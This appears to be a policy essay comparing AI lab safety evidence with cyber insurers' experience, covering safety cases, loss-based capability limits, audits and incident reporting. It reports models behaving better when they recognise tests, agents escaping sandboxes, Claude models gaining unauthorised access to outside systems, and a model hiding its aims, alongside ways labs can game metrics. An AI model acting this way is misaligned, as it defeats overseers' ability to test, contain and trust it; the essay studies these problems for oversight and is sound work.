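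In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases as part of the company's controls, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Some of its claims are specific enough to test. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An examiner could give the order without warning and time the response, but could do little to test a statement that the lab monitors its models closely. Marsh McLennan's brokers sought similarly specific evidence when they began asking companies how many computers their endpoint detection covered, not only whether they had it.

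A safety case is a way to organise evidence, so it can still consist entirely of self-report. It can also hide a weak assumption in tidy arithmetic. Suppose a lab argues that its tests would miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, that its monitoring would miss the model's actions 10 per cent of the time, and that containment would fail 10 per cent of the time:

chance that all three fail, if independent = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

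If a model that fools the tests can always fool the monitoring too, the chance of all three failures rises to 1 in 100. An examiner should therefore spend more time checking whether the failures are independent than whether the chance of each is 8 or 12 per cent.

### How a lab can improve the evidence without the model

A lab can make a model look safer just by choosing which tests to publish. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases. A test of 100 cases has about a 4 per cent chance of finding no more than one failure. If the lab runs ten such tests and publishes the best, the chance of reporting no more than one failure rises to 31 per cent. Nobody needs to lie, and researchers may honestly believe that the other nine tests were badly designed.

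A lab can truthfully report good results for a chatbot and leave out the version that runs code for its own staff, just as an insurance applicant can report using MFA when it protects only a single firewall. Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. A lab might test a model in January, give it access to email in March and publish the January results in April.

A recent dispute about limits on AI development shows how a technical measurement can also be open to gaming. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits on their models and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first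 stage of training. Labs usually report its logarithm, called loss:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next)

A lower loss means a stronger model. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems.

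Under a limit, a lab gains by making its model look weaker. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on routine code and 1.6 on unusual code. On a test split evenly between the two, its average loss is 0.90. If the lab changes the mix to 40 per cent routine and 60 per cent unusual, the same model's loss rises to 1.04, worse than GPT-3.5's on OpenAI's test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises a warning from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that labs can shift the figure through training choices and the format of the test. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders could not see such a change or compare labs.

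A lab could also stay within the limit and make its models stronger through reinforcement learning, which comes later and which loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of rewarding only measurable work.

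Pachocki's proposal combines loss with other measurements, so it is less naive than this may suggest. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Loss could still be a useful warning sign if an outside examiner held the test text and all labs used the same text.

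### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave better during a test without anyone at the lab intending it, whereas a company's server behaves better during a scan only if somebody has set it up to do so. By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use, and that some behaved better when they wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was over this awareness, which could weaken the tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

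The effect on a clean test result can be large. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, statisticians can usually conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it does so in fewer than 3 cases in 10,000. That assumes it would behave the same way outside the test. If it recognises some tests and always behaves well in them, only the others are informative:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests the model did not recognise

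If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the upper limit rises to 3 in 1,000. For a lab whose agents carry out a million tasks a week, that raises the limit from 300 incidents a week to 3,000. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper limit.

It is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5 but disagreed about the reason. Better training would produce these clean results, but so would the newer models knowing they were in a test. Testers could try removing the clues that give a test away, such as invented company names. If misbehaviour returned, recognition of the test would be the better explanation.

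### Practices that follow from the cyber record

Nobody has shown that the following practices would make AI safety evidence a better predictor of harm. Those that no lab or reviewer already follows are inferences from insurers' experience.

A lab should state exactly what its evidence covers. "We monitor our AI agents" leaves as much room for a narrow reading as International Control Services' answer about MFA did. A more useful statement would give the share of agent sessions monitored, the models involved and the kinds of work excluded. The lab should also say whether it ran its tests with safeguards on. At-Bay's figures on Akira victims were hard to use because they left out how many customers in total had the software, so a lab that reports blocked attempts should also report how many it missed in controlled tests.

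Evidence also needs a date and an expiry point. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's reports also give coverage dates. A newly discovered flaw can make a security scan outdated overnight. Similarly, a lab's evidence should expire when the lab gives a model new tools, removes a safeguard or trains a much stronger model. A time limit would still help with lapses that nobody notices. A monthly test of Anthropic's classifiers could have found the eleven-month gap within a month of its start, if the test had covered the right requests.

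Some tests should be unannounced, like NCSA's spot checks of websites in the 1990s. An outside examiner could choose dates at random and keep part of the test set secret from the lab. Secrecy would also make it harder for the lab to train a model on the questions, even by accident. The model might still recognize an unannounced test, so the examiner would also need tasks that resemble real work.

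Outside reviewers should be able to see what a lab withholds from the public. METR's changed view of Anthropic's monitoring is direct evidence for this, and METR already insists on the right to disclose whether a redaction matters to its conclusions. A reviewer could go further and say whether the withheld evidence made it more or less confident. A statement such as "The redacted examples made us less confident in the monitoring" would reveal no trade secrets. Breach investigators seldom give cyber insurers this kind of information.

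If a lab reported its incidents, others could check its safety claims against them. Insurers could test their application forms only once they had insurance claims to compare them with. Suppose a lab forecasts two cases a quarter in which an agent escapes its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If eight occur, the forecast was almost certainly too low, because an average of two would produce eight or more in only about one quarter in 900. A rating of "low" is much harder to check, since almost any number of incidents might fit it. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but many near misses fall outside the law's definition of such incidents.

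Labs also have to look for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering files for METR in August, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe. METR's request had thus improved Anthropic's account before METR reported anything. Labs should also publish how many transcripts they searched, since otherwise the lab that looks hardest will appear to have the worst models.

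A reviewer's income should not depend on its verdict. AI reviewers depend on labs for access, much as SOC 2 auditors depend on their clients for fees. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, and although it removed nothing, a reviewer who expects a veto may write more cautiously. Large labs could reduce this dependence by paying into a common fund that assigns reviewers for fixed terms. Another remedy would be to compare each reviewer's verdicts with later incidents, as an insurer could do with auditors. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help make auditors competent, but would do less to change who chooses them.

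### Cost, secrecy and the missing loss record

Better evidence takes money and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs during development. That is a serious expense for a company that competes on how quickly it trains models, and a lab that takes such care may fall behind those that don't. Competition similarly led insurers to drop their audits after 2000.

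The cost of outside review is a weaker objection. Audits cost too much for small cyber customers, but large labs can afford them. Six reviewers at $500,000 each would cost a lab $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest labs. Smaller developers would need a cheaper version. The wait for a verdict probably matters more than the fee, and reviewers who already work inside the lab can shorten the wait.

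The argument for secrecy is harder to dismiss. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. If so, publishing everything could speed up the race that makes safety evidence necessary. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A lab also has a commercial reason to call information dangerous, and outsiders cannot judge that claim without seeing the information, though reviewers with inside access can judge it for them. Some facts can be published safely. Anthropic could have told the public in August that its estimate was close to two without explaining how it had made its research faster.

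The most serious objection is that nobody has a loss record for AI catastrophes. Even a decade without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Near misses are more frequent, but they may have different causes. A lab could halve the number of agents that escape their sandboxes by fixing its network settings, without learning anything about a model that hides its aims until it has a better opportunity to act on them.

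Before ransomware, years of claims over stolen records had taught insurers little about backups. AI labs face a more serious form of this problem. Incident counts can show whether a lab's sandboxes and monitoring work against failures it has already seen. For failures it hasn't seen, the lab has to rely on argument and on deliberate attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Both are more convincing when someone outside the lab has tried to find flaws in them.
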